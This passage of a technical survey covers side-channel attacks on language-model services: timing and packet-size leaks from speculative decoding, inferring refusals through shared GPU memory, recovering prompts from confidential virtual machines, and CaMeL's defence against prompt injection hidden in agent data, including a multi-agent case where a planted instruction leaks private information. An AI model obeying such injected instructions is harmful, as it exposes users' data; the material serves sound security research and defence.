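To find out whether OpenAI used such methods, Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's answers to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. A later preview version answered the easy requests 10% faster than the harder ones, and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered them twice as fast. The formula gives a similar ratio for acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.5, but the researchers couldn't tell which method OpenAI was using.

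They then tried to distinguish requests on commercial services:

| Service | Choice | Signals used | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, API | Ordered or random numbers | Timing | 94.7% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus, API | Two known requests | Timing | 60% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus, API | Two known requests | Timing and packet sizes | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT website | Medical or programming question | Timing and packet sizes | 82% | 50% |
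| GPT-4o, ChatGPT website | Ten languages | Timing and packet sizes | 48% | 10% |

The first attempt on Claude did poorly because the service sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the gaps between packets didn't match the gaps between tokens. But each token came with more than 100 bytes of formatting, which let the researchers count the tokens in each packet from its size and correct the timing.

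On these services, Carlini and Nasr could distinguish between requests, topics or languages they had prepared for, but they didn't reconstruct what anyone had written. Some of the recorded patterns also went out of date. Over a month, the attack continued to work on Claude and gradually got worse on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, its accuracy suddenly fell to the level of guessing, perhaps because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about the attack in January 2024 and Anthropic that April.

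### Asking about a secret without seeing the answer

An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can learn more. Carlini and Nasr give the example of a research tool that combines a user's private question with a template and sends both to a language model. The tool's operator controls the template and can time the reply, but can't read the question or the reply.

The attacker adds a yes-or-no question about the secret that the large model can answer but the small draft model can't. If the draft model always guesses "no", the large model accepts the guess only when the true answer is "no". The second token arrives sooner after an acceptance, so the delay reveals the answer even though the attacker never sees the model's output.

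The researchers tested this on open models with a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Timing correctly showed whether the first digit matched a guess in 97.2% of cases with a 7-billion-parameter target model and 99.3% with a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper describes the method as a way to recover personal data such as phone or credit card numbers, but these would be harder to recover. Testing each digit of a 16-digit card number could take up to 144 questions, and at an error rate of 2.8%, about four answers would be wrong. The attacker would also need the victim's software to send the same secret repeatedly.

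### Identifying one of 50 known questions

Many services send all the tokens from one step in a single packet, so the packet's size shows roughly how many guesses the target model accepted. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used this to identify medical questions. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) therefore classifies their result as a leak through packet sizes and step boundaries, to which timing may contribute.

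The researchers took 50 questions about diseases and recorded the traffic from up to 30 answers to each. They trained a classifier on these recordings and tested it on five new answers per question. Guessing would have been right 2% of the time. The table shows the results for four kinds of speculative decoding:

| Method | Source of the guesses | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
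| REST | A store of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Sequences the model has already produced | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The target model's own internal features | 77.6% | 24% |

At a higher temperature, the wording of the model's answers to the same question varies more, so the pattern of correct guesses also varies more. This barely affected REST. Wei and colleagues attribute its results to a higher rate of correct guesses and a more stable pattern, because it takes its guesses from a fixed store of text. But each method ran with a different target model, and only EAGLE ran on a remote server, over 1,500 miles from the user, so some of the differences between the methods may come from the models or the network.

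Timing alone did much worse. On the EAGLE server, a classifier that used only the gaps between packets identified 14.4% of the questions at temperature 0.3 and 4.8% at 1.0. With simulated heavy load, those figures fell to 6.4% and 2.8%. The researchers say that load doesn't affect their packet-size method, but on this server they combined packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. Long delays might therefore still interfere with the method.

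Padding tokens to hide their lengths doesn't stop the attack, because a packet with three padded tokens is still larger than a packet with one. With this padding and a temperature of 0.3, the classifier still identified about 80% of the questions for BiLD and 40% to 50% for LADE.

### Why an unknown question is harder to read

Identifying one of 50 equally likely questions takes 5.6 bits of information, while identifying a ten-word question with 100 plausible options for each word takes 66 bits. The watcher in these experiments also had recordings of the answers to all 50 questions. If a user had asked something else, the classifier would still have named one of the 50.

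Wei and colleagues tested whether exact wording mattered by training the classifier on the original questions and testing it on paraphrases. It then identified at most 40% with REST, 20% with BiLD and 18.8% with LADE. They also trained it on questions about 50 common diseases without using the list of test questions. It was right 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing, but a prediction counted as right if the predicted disease had similar symptoms to the actual one. Such a prediction could suggest what kind of illness a user was asking about without revealing the question.

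Wei and colleagues also mention *Wiretapping LLMs* (2025), in which Soleimani, Jia and colleagues inferred private attributes from the traffic of medical and financial applications.

REST can also leak its store of earlier conversations to a user. If several tokens arrive together, the target model has accepted guesses from the store, so that sequence must be in it. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours by asking the model to continue sequences they had already found. They used a public collection of conversations, but an operator might fill the store with customers' chats. The researchers recommend using only public data and removing personal details.

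### What the length of an answer reveals

A service that doesn't stream its answers hides the gaps between tokens but not the total time, which grows with the number of tokens. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used the total time to identify the language of a translation. Tokenizers split some languages into shorter pieces than others. Suppose a model generates 50 tokens a second and the watcher sees a translation of 400 bytes. The translation takes two seconds at four bytes per token and four seconds at two bytes per token. Dividing the size by the time therefore gives a clue to the language.

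Zhang and colleagues combined this clue with the ratio of the translation's length to the original's. For three translation models on a remote server, they identified the language in 76% to 83% of cases, from 10 to 13 possible languages. They always identified Chinese and Russian correctly but had more difficulty with related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese. These results are for a watcher who sees 50 translations into the same language from a server that handles one request at a time. With exact token counts from one translation, the success rate for one of the models was 48%, compared with 82.5% for 50 translations.

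Length can also reveal a classifier's decision if the model explains it. For example, when Google's Gemma 2 judged whether two arguments were similar, its explanations were longer if it decided that they weren't. Across 12 tasks with two possible answers, inferring Gemma 2's answer from the token count was correct in 63% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points when the examples in the prompt exaggerated the natural difference in length.

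With these more revealing prompts, a timing attack on GPT-4o over the internet was right 74.7% of the time. The watcher had to send test requests every minute to correct for changes in the service's speed. The correlation between token count and time was at least 0.987 on the researchers' own computer but only 0.370 for GPT-4o, so token count explained about 14% of the variation in GPT-4o's time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that speculative decoding may be one reason for the weaker correlation. If so, it makes the total length harder to infer but also leaks information through the timing gaps.

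They also describe a possible leak from filters, which they did not test. If a model checks a text against rules in its system prompt and explains each violation, a longer answer suggests more violations. Someone could use this to learn about the hidden rules even if an app showed only the final verdict.

### Newer models and services

Some newer models predict several tokens ahead themselves, which is called multi-token prediction. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) applies the same formula to this technique. With two predictions, a step produces $1 + a + a^2$ tokens on average, so the number of tokens per step still depends on how predictable the text is. In *NetEcho*, Zhang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek uses multi-token prediction in its commercial service and that it could cause a similar leak.

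In a 2026 benchmark of newer open models by Pouryousef and colleagues, a classifier that used only the timing of the answer still identified the kind of task in 55.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Code and mathematics generally had longer gaps than summaries, though the researchers couldn't separate token generation time from delays in sending the tokens.

Evidence from commercial services is thinner, and in the 2025 tests by McDonald and Bar Or, timing was usually the weaker signal.

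### The speed and bandwidth each defence gives up

Turning off speculative decoding removes its leak but makes the service slower or more expensive. Leviathan and colleagues measured a two- to threefold speed-up on one model. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, at an acceptance rate of 80%, it raises throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B and doubles it for Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token. Turning it off would therefore cut throughput by about 40% for the 70B model and 50% for the 405B model.

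Carlini and Nasr recommend sending one token at fixed intervals instead. If no token is ready, the service sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it holds the extra ones back. In their calculations for GPT-4o, sending a message every 10 milliseconds added almost no delay but increased traffic by 50% to 300%. An interval of 80 milliseconds kept the extra traffic below 10% and delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds.

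The right interval depends on how fast the model generates tokens. Sending a token every 80 milliseconds limits the service to 12.5 tokens a second, so a model that can write 50 would take four times as long to deliver an answer. Pouryousef and colleagues measured median gaps between tokens of only 19 to 52 milliseconds for open models. Real and empty messages also have to be the same size, or a watcher can ignore the empty ones. The stream still ends when the answer does, so the answer's length remains visible unless the service keeps sending empty messages afterward.

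Wei and colleagues tested defences against their packet-size attack at a temperature of 0.8. Small differences in this table mean little, because the amount of training data varied between tests:

| Defence | LADE | BiLD | REST | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 49% | 100% | None |
| Up to 48 random bytes per packet | 4% | 5% | 27% | 5 to 8 times as many bytes of text |
| Tokens from 20 steps sent together | 9% | 11% | 52% | Text arrives in bursts |
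| Every packet padded to 1,024 bytes | 3% | 2% | 2% | About 230 times as many bytes of text |

The figures for padding overstate the proportional increase in packet size because they leave out the formatting and encryption data in each packet. If that data takes 91 bytes, as in Cloudflare's example, padding to 1,024 bytes makes packets about 12 times as large, while random padding makes them only about a quarter larger. Padding doesn't delay the text, but it doesn't hide the timing either. Grouping reduces both the size and timing signals, but if each step takes 60 milliseconds, grouping 20 steps makes the user wait 1.2 seconds for new text.

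Hiding the length of the whole answer can add more overhead. For translations, Zhang and colleagues considered delaying every reply until it took as long as a reply in the language that needs the most tokens. This would increase the average time by 93% for one model and about 13% for the other two. The service would also have to pad the text, adding 67% to 108% to its length. For classifiers, they tried asking the model for a 60-word explanation, which adds almost no overhead. On three especially leaky tasks, this reduced the attack's success rate from 88.2% to 61.9% for GPT-4o, but the rate for Gemma 2 rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%.

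## Refusals inferred from shared hardware

Padding and fixed intervals can hide an answer from someone monitoring the network, but not from a program on the same server, which can observe the hardware while the model is working. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran such a program on one graphics processor (GPU) and a language model on another. The program could sometimes detect whether the model had refused a request, without contacting the model or reading its traffic.

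Cloud companies rent out individual GPUs in the same server to different customers. Each GPU has its own memory and caches. The customers may still not be fully isolated from each other, because the GPUs also use the server's main memory and may reach it through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes.

### How one GPU slows another

If a model is too large for its GPU's own memory, the software can keep part of it in main memory and move data back and forth while the model generates text. The attack works as follows:

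1. While the victim's model generates an answer, its GPU keeps sending data to main memory.
2. The observer's program repeatedly reads its own data from main memory and times the reads. They take slightly longer while the memory controller is busy with the victim's data.
3. The slowdown ends when the answer does, so its duration indicates how many tokens the model generated.
4. If the model's refusals are shorter than its answers, a short slowdown suggests a refusal.

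The program needs no administrator rights and reads only its own data. In one test with a real model, its reads took only about 6 nanoseconds longer than the usual 872, so the researchers had to combine the readings from each half-second to detect the slowdown.

The slowdown depended less on how much data the victim's GPU moved than on how widely it spread the data across memory. At 4 gigabytes per second, reusing a small region had almost no effect on the observer, while spreading the same traffic over a large region delayed the observer's reads by 80 nanoseconds. Song and colleagues attribute this to the IOMMU, a component that translates the addresses a GPU uses into physical locations in memory. It stores recent translations, but if the GPU uses too many different pages, the IOMMU has to look up the rest in tables in main memory, and those lookups compete with the observer's reads.

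The slowdown disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on. This is good evidence for their explanation, though they didn't observe the lookups directly, and turning off the IOMMU may change other things about how data reaches memory.

### From answer length to refusals

To turn durations into lengths, the researchers recorded a model producing answers of known length. They then restarted the model and estimated the lengths of new answers. The rank correlation between estimated and true length was about 0.99, where 1 means the answers were ranked in exactly the right order. The result was similar for five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

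In those tests, however, the researchers had set the length of each answer. When the model could stop on its own, within a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. This range is more relevant to refusals, because their length depends on what the model writes.

To detect refusals, the program only had to sort slowdowns into short and long. Song and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 0.5. This measure averages the share of refusals and the share of ordinary answers that the program classified correctly.

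| Model | Runs reported | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.65 and 0.82; one run failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | No better than guessing in one run; two runs failed |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | No usable difference in duration |

The best result, an accuracy of 95.5%, comes from a single run that classified 42 of 44 prompts correctly. With so few prompts, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

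Detection failed on Llama and Mistral for different reasons. Llama's answers took 90 to 120 seconds longer than its refusals, but the program couldn't measure the difference reliably. Mistral refused only two of 22 forbidden prompts and answered the others at full length, so there were almost no refusals to detect.

Even at its best accuracy, the program would produce many false alarms if refusals were rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests and refuses ten of them. If the program classifies 95.5% of both kinds correctly, it will catch nine or ten refusals but also flag about 45 ordinary answers. At 82%, it will catch about eight refusals and flag 178 ordinary answers. Real users also ask questions with one-line answers, which look like refusals to anyone who sees only the duration.

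### When the attack fails

The hardest part is working out where one answer ends and the next begins. The normal read time drifts over several minutes, so the program may miss an answer or split it. In the length tests on the three larger models, the attack worked in six of nine fresh runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 88%.

The requests also have to arrive one at a time. With pauses of a second or less, the slowdowns from consecutive answers merged into one. When the model handled two requests at once, the program detected only two slowdowns across 60 requests. A busy commercial service handles many requests at once, so this version of the attack wouldn't work on it.

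The shared memory also has to be under load, because the attack failed on an otherwise idle server. The observer can create this load, but doing so uses resources, and the server's operator could notice it.

Finally, the attack requires the victim's GPU to send data to main memory steadily. It worked on models run with the programs Transformers and SGLang, which kept some of the model's weights in main memory. It failed against an unmodified setup of vLLM with LMCache, a program that stores the KV cache in main memory. In four tests, the observer couldn't even tell whether the model was active, with an AUC of 0.495 to 0.497, where 0.5 is guessing. Traffic peaked at 8.47 gigabytes per second in one test but came in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with little in between.

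Song and colleagues suspect that the bursts explain the failure, but the SGLang test ran on a different server, so the hardware may also have mattered. They estimate that the victim must send at least 2 gigabytes per second on average. That threshold doesn't apply to every machine, because on their workstation they detected the activity of a small model that sent less than half as much.

Together, these conditions make a large commercial chatbot an unlikely target. A company is much more exposed if it rents one GPU in a shared server, runs a model slightly too large for that GPU, and has a few users who send occasional requests.

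### What a refusal reveals about someone else

An outsider who times DALL·E's rejections or tests a chatbot's guardrail writes the prompt and wants to learn about the filter. The program in this attack has no access to the prompt or the answer. If the attack works, it reveals that another customer, or one of that customer's users, sent a prompt that the model treated as forbidden.

A refusal inferred from shared hardware is information about a person or company rather than about the filter. It doesn't reveal what the prompt said or who wrote it, and it isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because models also refuse harmless requests. The inference is more damaging if the observer already knows who is using the GPU. For example, a long series of refusals could reveal that a company is testing its model's safety.

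Rate limits and tools that detect repeated probing don't help here, because the observer sends no requests. For the same reason, the observer can't repeat a prompt to average out the noise.

An input filter might incidentally hide its own refusals. If it blocks a prompt before the model starts generating an answer, the observer should see no slowdown. Only the model's own refusals would then be visible, unless the filter is also a large model that uses main memory in the same way. Song and colleagues didn't test a service with a separate filter.

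### Separate controllers and steady memory use

The more reliable of the two defences tested is to give customers who don't trust each other GPUs and memory on different memory controllers. On a server with two processor sockets, a victim using the same controller as the observer slowed the observer's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while a victim using the other controller slowed them by only 0.3 nanoseconds. Repeating the test with the observer on the other socket gave nearly the same result.

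This restricts where a cloud company can place its customers. The researchers' server had six GPUs but only two sockets, so six customers with one GPU each couldn't all have had their own controller. The company also has to keep each customer's data in memory attached to the right socket. Song and colleagues didn't measure how much speed would be lost or how much hardware would go unused.

The second defence makes the victim use the same amount of memory whatever it is doing. The researchers tested this with two artificial workloads, one using a small region of memory and the other a large one. They padded the smaller workload by making it access extra memory, and let the observer retrain its classifier on the new measurements. The observer's balanced accuracy fell from 0.96 without the defence to 0.70 with 64 mebibytes of padding and 0.47 with 256, which is no better than guessing.

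That test didn't involve refusals, which the observer detects from how long the slowdown lasts. Suppose a refusal takes 5 seconds and an answer takes 60. If both use 256 mebibytes while the model is generating, their slowdowns look equally strong, but the refusal's ends 55 seconds sooner. To hide the refusal, the server would have to continue the extra memory traffic after the model had finished, at the same speed as the real traffic, because speed also affects the slowdown. The researchers didn't measure how much this defence would slow a real service or how much energy it would use.

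Turning off the IOMMU would remove the signal, but the IOMMU also stops devices from accessing memory they shouldn't. Using a model that fits in the GPU's own memory would be safer, because the GPU should rarely need to send data to main memory.

### Refusals as long as answers

Operators could also make refusals as long as ordinary answers by having the model keep generating. Delaying the refusal, as Villa and colleagues proposed for DALL·E, wouldn't help here, because the memory traffic stops when the model stops generating, even if the user receives the text later.

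Longer refusals needn't burden users. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. The paper also studies how 16 models responded to 200 harmful prompts. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and Llama-3.1-8B gave none in 77%, but most newer models gave reasons. Across all models, 39% of refusals included safer help, such as information or advice.

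A refusal that gives reasons and offers help is presumably longer than a bare one, and so harder to distinguish from an ordinary answer by duration. But models offered such help least often when the request involved sexual or violent harm. If only those refusals stayed short, a short slowdown would point to the most sensitive requests.

The server could have the model generate hidden text after a short refusal, instead of making the refusal itself longer. The user would get the refusal immediately, but the observer would see a longer slowdown. The length of the hidden text should vary as much as the length of real answers, because a fixed total would be easy to recognise.

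Making refusals as long as answers takes extra computation, and the amount depends mainly on how often the model refuses. Suppose the average answer has 400 tokens and the average refusal has 20. If the model refuses 2 of every 100 requests, lengthening the refusals increases the number of tokens it generates by about 2%. If it refuses 20, the increase is 23%. The extra tokens also keep the GPU busy when it could be working on the next request. None of the studies discussed here tested this defence against an observer on the same hardware.

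### Prompts read from confidential virtual machines

Song and colleagues found that memory contention crossed process, container and user account boundaries, but they report no test across virtual machines, which large cloud companies commonly use to separate customers. Confidential virtual machines offer stronger protection by encrypting the customer's memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. Companies use them to run language models on private data.

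Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues showed in *TDXRay* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) that a server's operator could still recover prompts from such a machine. They tested Intel's version, TDX. Their attacker controls the host, the software that manages the virtual machines, and so has far more power than another customer with a GPU in the same server.

The leak occurs before the model runs, when a program on the server's main processor splits the prompt into tokens. The program looks up each token's number in a table in memory, and the location it accesses depends on the token. The host can't read the table, but it can temporarily block access to parts of memory and see which part the program tries to use. It then checks the processor's cache to narrow the location down to 64 bytes. Because most models' vocabularies are public, the host can work out which token belongs at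 that location.

The host first has to find the table by sending its own prompts to the model. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2, but the table then stays in place until the program restarts. After that, the host can recover a user's prompt from a single reading. Hornetz and colleagues tested this on 500 one-sentence questions and on 500 made-up customer profiles:

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
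|---|---|---|
| Questions recovered perfectly | 57% | 63% |
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Profiles with all credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Another language model cleaned up the text recovered for the questions. The tests used small models in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, and assumed that the host had already found the table. The attack doesn't require the model's weights, and encrypting the GPU's memory doesn't stop it, because the prompt leaks from the main processor. A model with a secret vocabulary would be harder to attack.

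The same method could probably reveal answers too, since the program uses another table to turn the model's tokens back into text. Hornetz and colleagues expect this to work but didn't test it. If it does, the host could read a refusal word for word instead of guessing from the answer's length.

Their main defence is a table that the program accesses in the same way whichever token it needs. This made each lookup about 50 to 370 times slower, but each token still took only microseconds. Even at 10 microseconds per token, a 1,000-token prompt would take a hundredth of a second, far less than the model usually needs to answer it. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security notice about the attack, likewise recommends fixing the software inside the virtual machine. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) places such techniques outside the threat model of AMD's own confidential machines.

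## Whether and why guardrail scopes leave side channels out

Intel and AMD both exclude side channels of this kind from the threat models of their confidential machines, so customers who read those documents know that they have to deal with the threat some other way. The guardrails that companies put around language models check text, and these attacks mostly rely on something else, but a guardrail excludes side channels in the same sense only if its documentation states the exclusion. If the documentation never mentions side channels, customers may wrongly assume that the product covers them.

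### What the documents cover

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, names side-channel attacks in its 2025 list for language-model applications. They appear in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry about people who overuse or copy a model. The entry warns that attackers may exploit a model's input filters to harvest its weights and details of its architecture. It advises developers to restrict token probabilities and biases, and to limit the model's access to networks and internal services. It doesn't mention response times, prompt caches or packet sizes.

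The entry therefore includes side channels, but only narrowly. The filters in the earlier cases revealed training data, other customers' pictures or their own place in the system, but not model weights. Carlini and colleagues, whose paper the entry lists as a reference, recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, but they used token probabilities rather than a filter. The heading also fits poorly because several of the earlier attacks need only one request or none.

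Researchers who study guardrails define them by what they check. Wang and colleagues describe a guardrail as a function that takes a prompt, a reply or the model's internal features and returns "allow" or "block". *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compares several commercial guardrails, including Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. It describes them as classifiers that score a text for risk and suppress it if the score exceeds a threshold. Neither definition mentions side channels, and both papers treat the time a guardrail takes as a delay for users. Wang and colleagues come closest when they note that a guardrail that explains its decisions might create new openings for attackers.

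The table also includes CaMeL, a defence for software agents, and a later proposal for using it in companies, both described below.

| Document or definition | Main concern | Side channels |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP on unbounded consumption | Overuse and copying of models | Included, as a way to steal a model |
| OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* | Exposure of the operator's instructions | Not mentioned |
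| Guardrail definition by Wang and colleagues | Attempts to bypass a model's safety training | Not mentioned |
| Guardrail definition by Kuamr and colleagues | Harmful or forbidden output | Not mentioned |
| CaMeL | Instructions hidden in an agent's data | Acknowledged, only partly prevented |
| *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) | Use of CaMeL in companies | Included, with proposed fixes |
| Intel's confidential machines | A cloud operator who reads or alters memory | Excluded for caches and similar hardware |
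| AMD's confidential machines | A cloud operator who reads or alters memory | Excluded for the techniques in *TDXRay* |

Only the hardware makers here explicitly exclude side channels. The two guardrail definitions do not mention them, which is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice.

### CaMeL's guarantee and its limits

Debenedetti, first author of the study of filters that leak training data, also led the work on CaMeL (2025), which protects agents from prompt injections hidden in the material they read.

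Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. An ordinary agent reads the request and the notes as one text, so if an attacker has added an instruction to the notes, the agent may follow it. CaMeL separates the two:

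1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and returns the two values.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches labels called capabilities to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
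4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. If the notes supplied an unfamiliar address, it can ask the user to approve the email.

An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the attacker can only change the value of a variable. That could still let them steal the document by replacing Bob's address with their own. Willison's earlier two-model design had this flaw, and CaMeL added the labels to fix it. Willison calls CaMeL the first defence against prompt injection he has seen that claims strong guarantees, and he likes that it doesn't rely on another model to spot attacks.

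CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and the values that go into them, but an attacker can still influence what the user reads. If someone has planted false claims in a document, the agent may repeat them in a summary. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this problem was explicitly left out of CaMeL's scope. Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as adding an event to a calendar if an email turns out to be an invitation. CaMeL then asks the user for approval, but people who have to approve many actions tend to stop reading the requests.

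The CaMeL paper gives side channels as another limit, concluding that the system "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks". It demonstrates two side channels against CaMeL and discusses a third, based on timing, that the implementation mitigates.

The first type of leak comes from an indirect dependency. Suppose an agent's program fetches a public exchange rate once for every unpaid invoice in a confidential file. Each request contains only public data, so the rules allow it. But whoever runs the exchange-rate website can learn how many invoices are unpaid by counting the requests.

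The second comes from errors. Suppose a program checks an account balance, stops with an error if it is below $1,000, and otherwise sends a routine confirmation. Someone who expects the confirmation and doesn't receive it can infer that the balance is low. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that such an error leaks one bit per run. If an attacker could choose a new threshold for every run, ten runs would be enough to find a whole-dollar balance between $0 and $1,023.

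The third comes from running time. If a program does more work for some secret values than for others, an outsider who can time it learns something about the secret.

CaMeL's labels miss the first two leaks because a label follows a value from one variable to the next. When a secret determines whether a step happens, the step may contain no secret value. The interpreter could treat everything that follows such a decision as confidential, but it would soon have to restrict or ask about harmless actions too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* adds that handling these leaks properly makes it harder to keep the checking software small enough to verify.

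### How an agent's builder could reduce these leaks

*Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes fixes for all three leaks and argues that they would suppress the most practical side channels without changing the label system. The builder would restrict loops, replace errors with an ordinary result that records success or failure, and make the program take the same steps and the same time in either case. Sensitive operations would always take as long as their slowest case, and the agent would call its tools in a fixed order at fixed times.

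The change to error handling takes little work, but it isn't enough if the program still does something visible only after a success. In the bank example, the agent would have to send the confirmation, or a message that looks like it, whatever the balance, which the user may not want.

Hiding the running time could add much more overhead. Suppose a task needs five tool calls that usually take 1 second each but can take 20. If the agent always waits for the slowest case, the task takes 100 seconds instead of 5. Waiting for the slowest case is often practical in cryptographic software because its operations are short and predictable. An agent that calls websites and language models would have to set a time limit for each call and abandon any call that exceeded it.

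CaMeL's guarantee also depends on how the agent is used. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines a system of several cooperating agents in which an attacker plants an instruction in a database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both receive the instruction as tool output, so CaMeL prevents it from changing their plans. The email agent's planning model, however, reads the instruction directly, and the attacker can use that agent to send out private information. Protecting each agent therefore doesn't automatically protect the group. Buyers of a protected agent need to know how it is assumed to be used, as well as which attacks it withstands.

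### The case for leaving side channels out

A guardrail's verdict depends on the text it receives. In the notation of Kuamr and colleagues, a commercial guardrail computes a risk score $S(y)$ for a text $y$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$G(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } S(y) \le \tau \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula doesn't include when the user receives the result or the size of the packets that carry it. Two services could run the same guardrail and get the same verdicts, but if one sends rejections immediately and the other delays them, only the first reveals its verdicts through timing. The guardrail's vendor can't promise that a service won't leak, because it doesn't control how the service uses the verdict.

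For the same reason, better classification wouldn't help. Even a guardrail that blocked every harmful text and no harmless ones would leave packet sizes exposed. In many cases, whoever runs the server or the network connection has to make the fix. A guardrail can't move a customer's data to another memory controller, change how a model provider groups tokens or separate two customers' caches.

Testing for side channels also takes different skills from evaluating a guardrail, which a team can do by giving it labelled prompts and counting its mistakes. For their side-channel work, Hornetz and colleagues used three generations of Intel server processors, fixed the clock speeds to reduce noise and had to work out undocumented details of the hardware. A guardrail vendor that hired people with these skills would spend money on finding problems it couldn't fix.

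Some attacks also require access that few outsiders have. For example, the operator of a cloud server can watch a confidential machine's memory accesses, but an ordinary customer can't. A small company that runs a chatbot for a furniture shop can reasonably worry first about the chatbot giving customers other people's addresses.

Incident records are weak support for that order of priorities because they leave out attacks that nobody notices. OWASP (2026) used real incidents for the first time in the 2026 edition of its list. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for the rest. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on the incidents alone,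 which the project's leaders attribute to the effort companies put into preventing it. Passive eavesdropping leaves no trace at the service, so a low count could mean either that such attacks are rare or that nobody has detected them.

A narrow scope also makes a product's claims easier to check. CaMeL can give a strong guarantee about actions because it doesn't promise to prevent misleading summaries. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that the 2026 OWASP list is similarly limited to models that serve as one component of an application, and that it refers readers to a separate list for models that act through tools and keep memories between sessions. An exclusion of side channels would be much more useful if it also told readers where to find guidance on those risks.

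### How hardware makers exclude them

According to Hornetz and colleagues, Intel's threat model for its confidential machines excludes leaks through caches and other shared parts of the processor, leaving developers to assess and contain them. The researchers say most of these developers lack practical, general-purpose tools for doing so, and describe such exclusions as typical of vendors in this field.

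Intel did try to limit side channels by making it harder for the cloud operator to run a confidential virtual machine one instruction at a time, and by stopping the operator from directly accessing the tables that control the machine's memory. But the operator still has to manage memory and move machines between servers, so Intel also provided commands for blocking parts of that memory. Hornetz and colleagues used these commands to get around much of the protection.

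Developers can fix the token lookups that expose prompts, but according to Hornetz and colleagues, fixing the underlying cache leaks would require hardware changes. Excluding side channels therefore made developers responsible for a problem they could only partly solve.

The exclusion is also harder to defend for a confidential machine than for a guardrail. People pay for a confidential machine because it is supposed to hide their data from the cloud operator. If the operator can recover prompts from memory accesses, the machine has failed at its main purpose, even if its threat model excludes that attack. A content filter's main purpose is to stop harmful text, and it can still do that when its response time reveals that it acted. But Intel's customers can learn about the exclusion from the threat model, while guardrail customers get no such warning if the documentation never mentions timing.

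### What the application's builder controls

The argument that guardrails only check text explains why they can't detect side channels. It doesn't excuse the people who build them into an application, because many of the leaks come from decisions made at that stage. The builder often decides:

- whether a guardrail checks the prompt before the model answers, at the same time or afterwards
- which message and status code the user receives after a block
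- whether the answer arrives as a stream or all at once
- whether the app passes on token probabilities
- what comes first in the prompt, and so which users can share cached text

Inferring these decisions doesn't require access to the hardware. It doesn't always require an unusual vantage point either, because any user of an app can time its replies.

Some of the testing is also simpler than the argument about skills suggests. Kumar and colleagues recorded the verdict and the delay for every text they gave a guardrail. Comparing the delays for accepted and rejected texts would show whether the guardrail's own speed revealed its verdict. But their setup ran every guardrail after the model had finished, so it couldn't show the much larger difference that arises when a filter blocks a prompt before the model answers it. To measure that difference, a team would have to time the complete application,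 which any load-testing tool can do.

Common ways of scoring guardrails may even discourage builders from fixing a leak. Suppose a model takes 5 seconds to answer, an input filter takes 0.1 seconds, and the filter blocks 10% of requests. Permitted requests then take 5.1 seconds and blocked ones 0.1, for an average of

$$0.9 \times 5.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 4.6 \text{ seconds}$$

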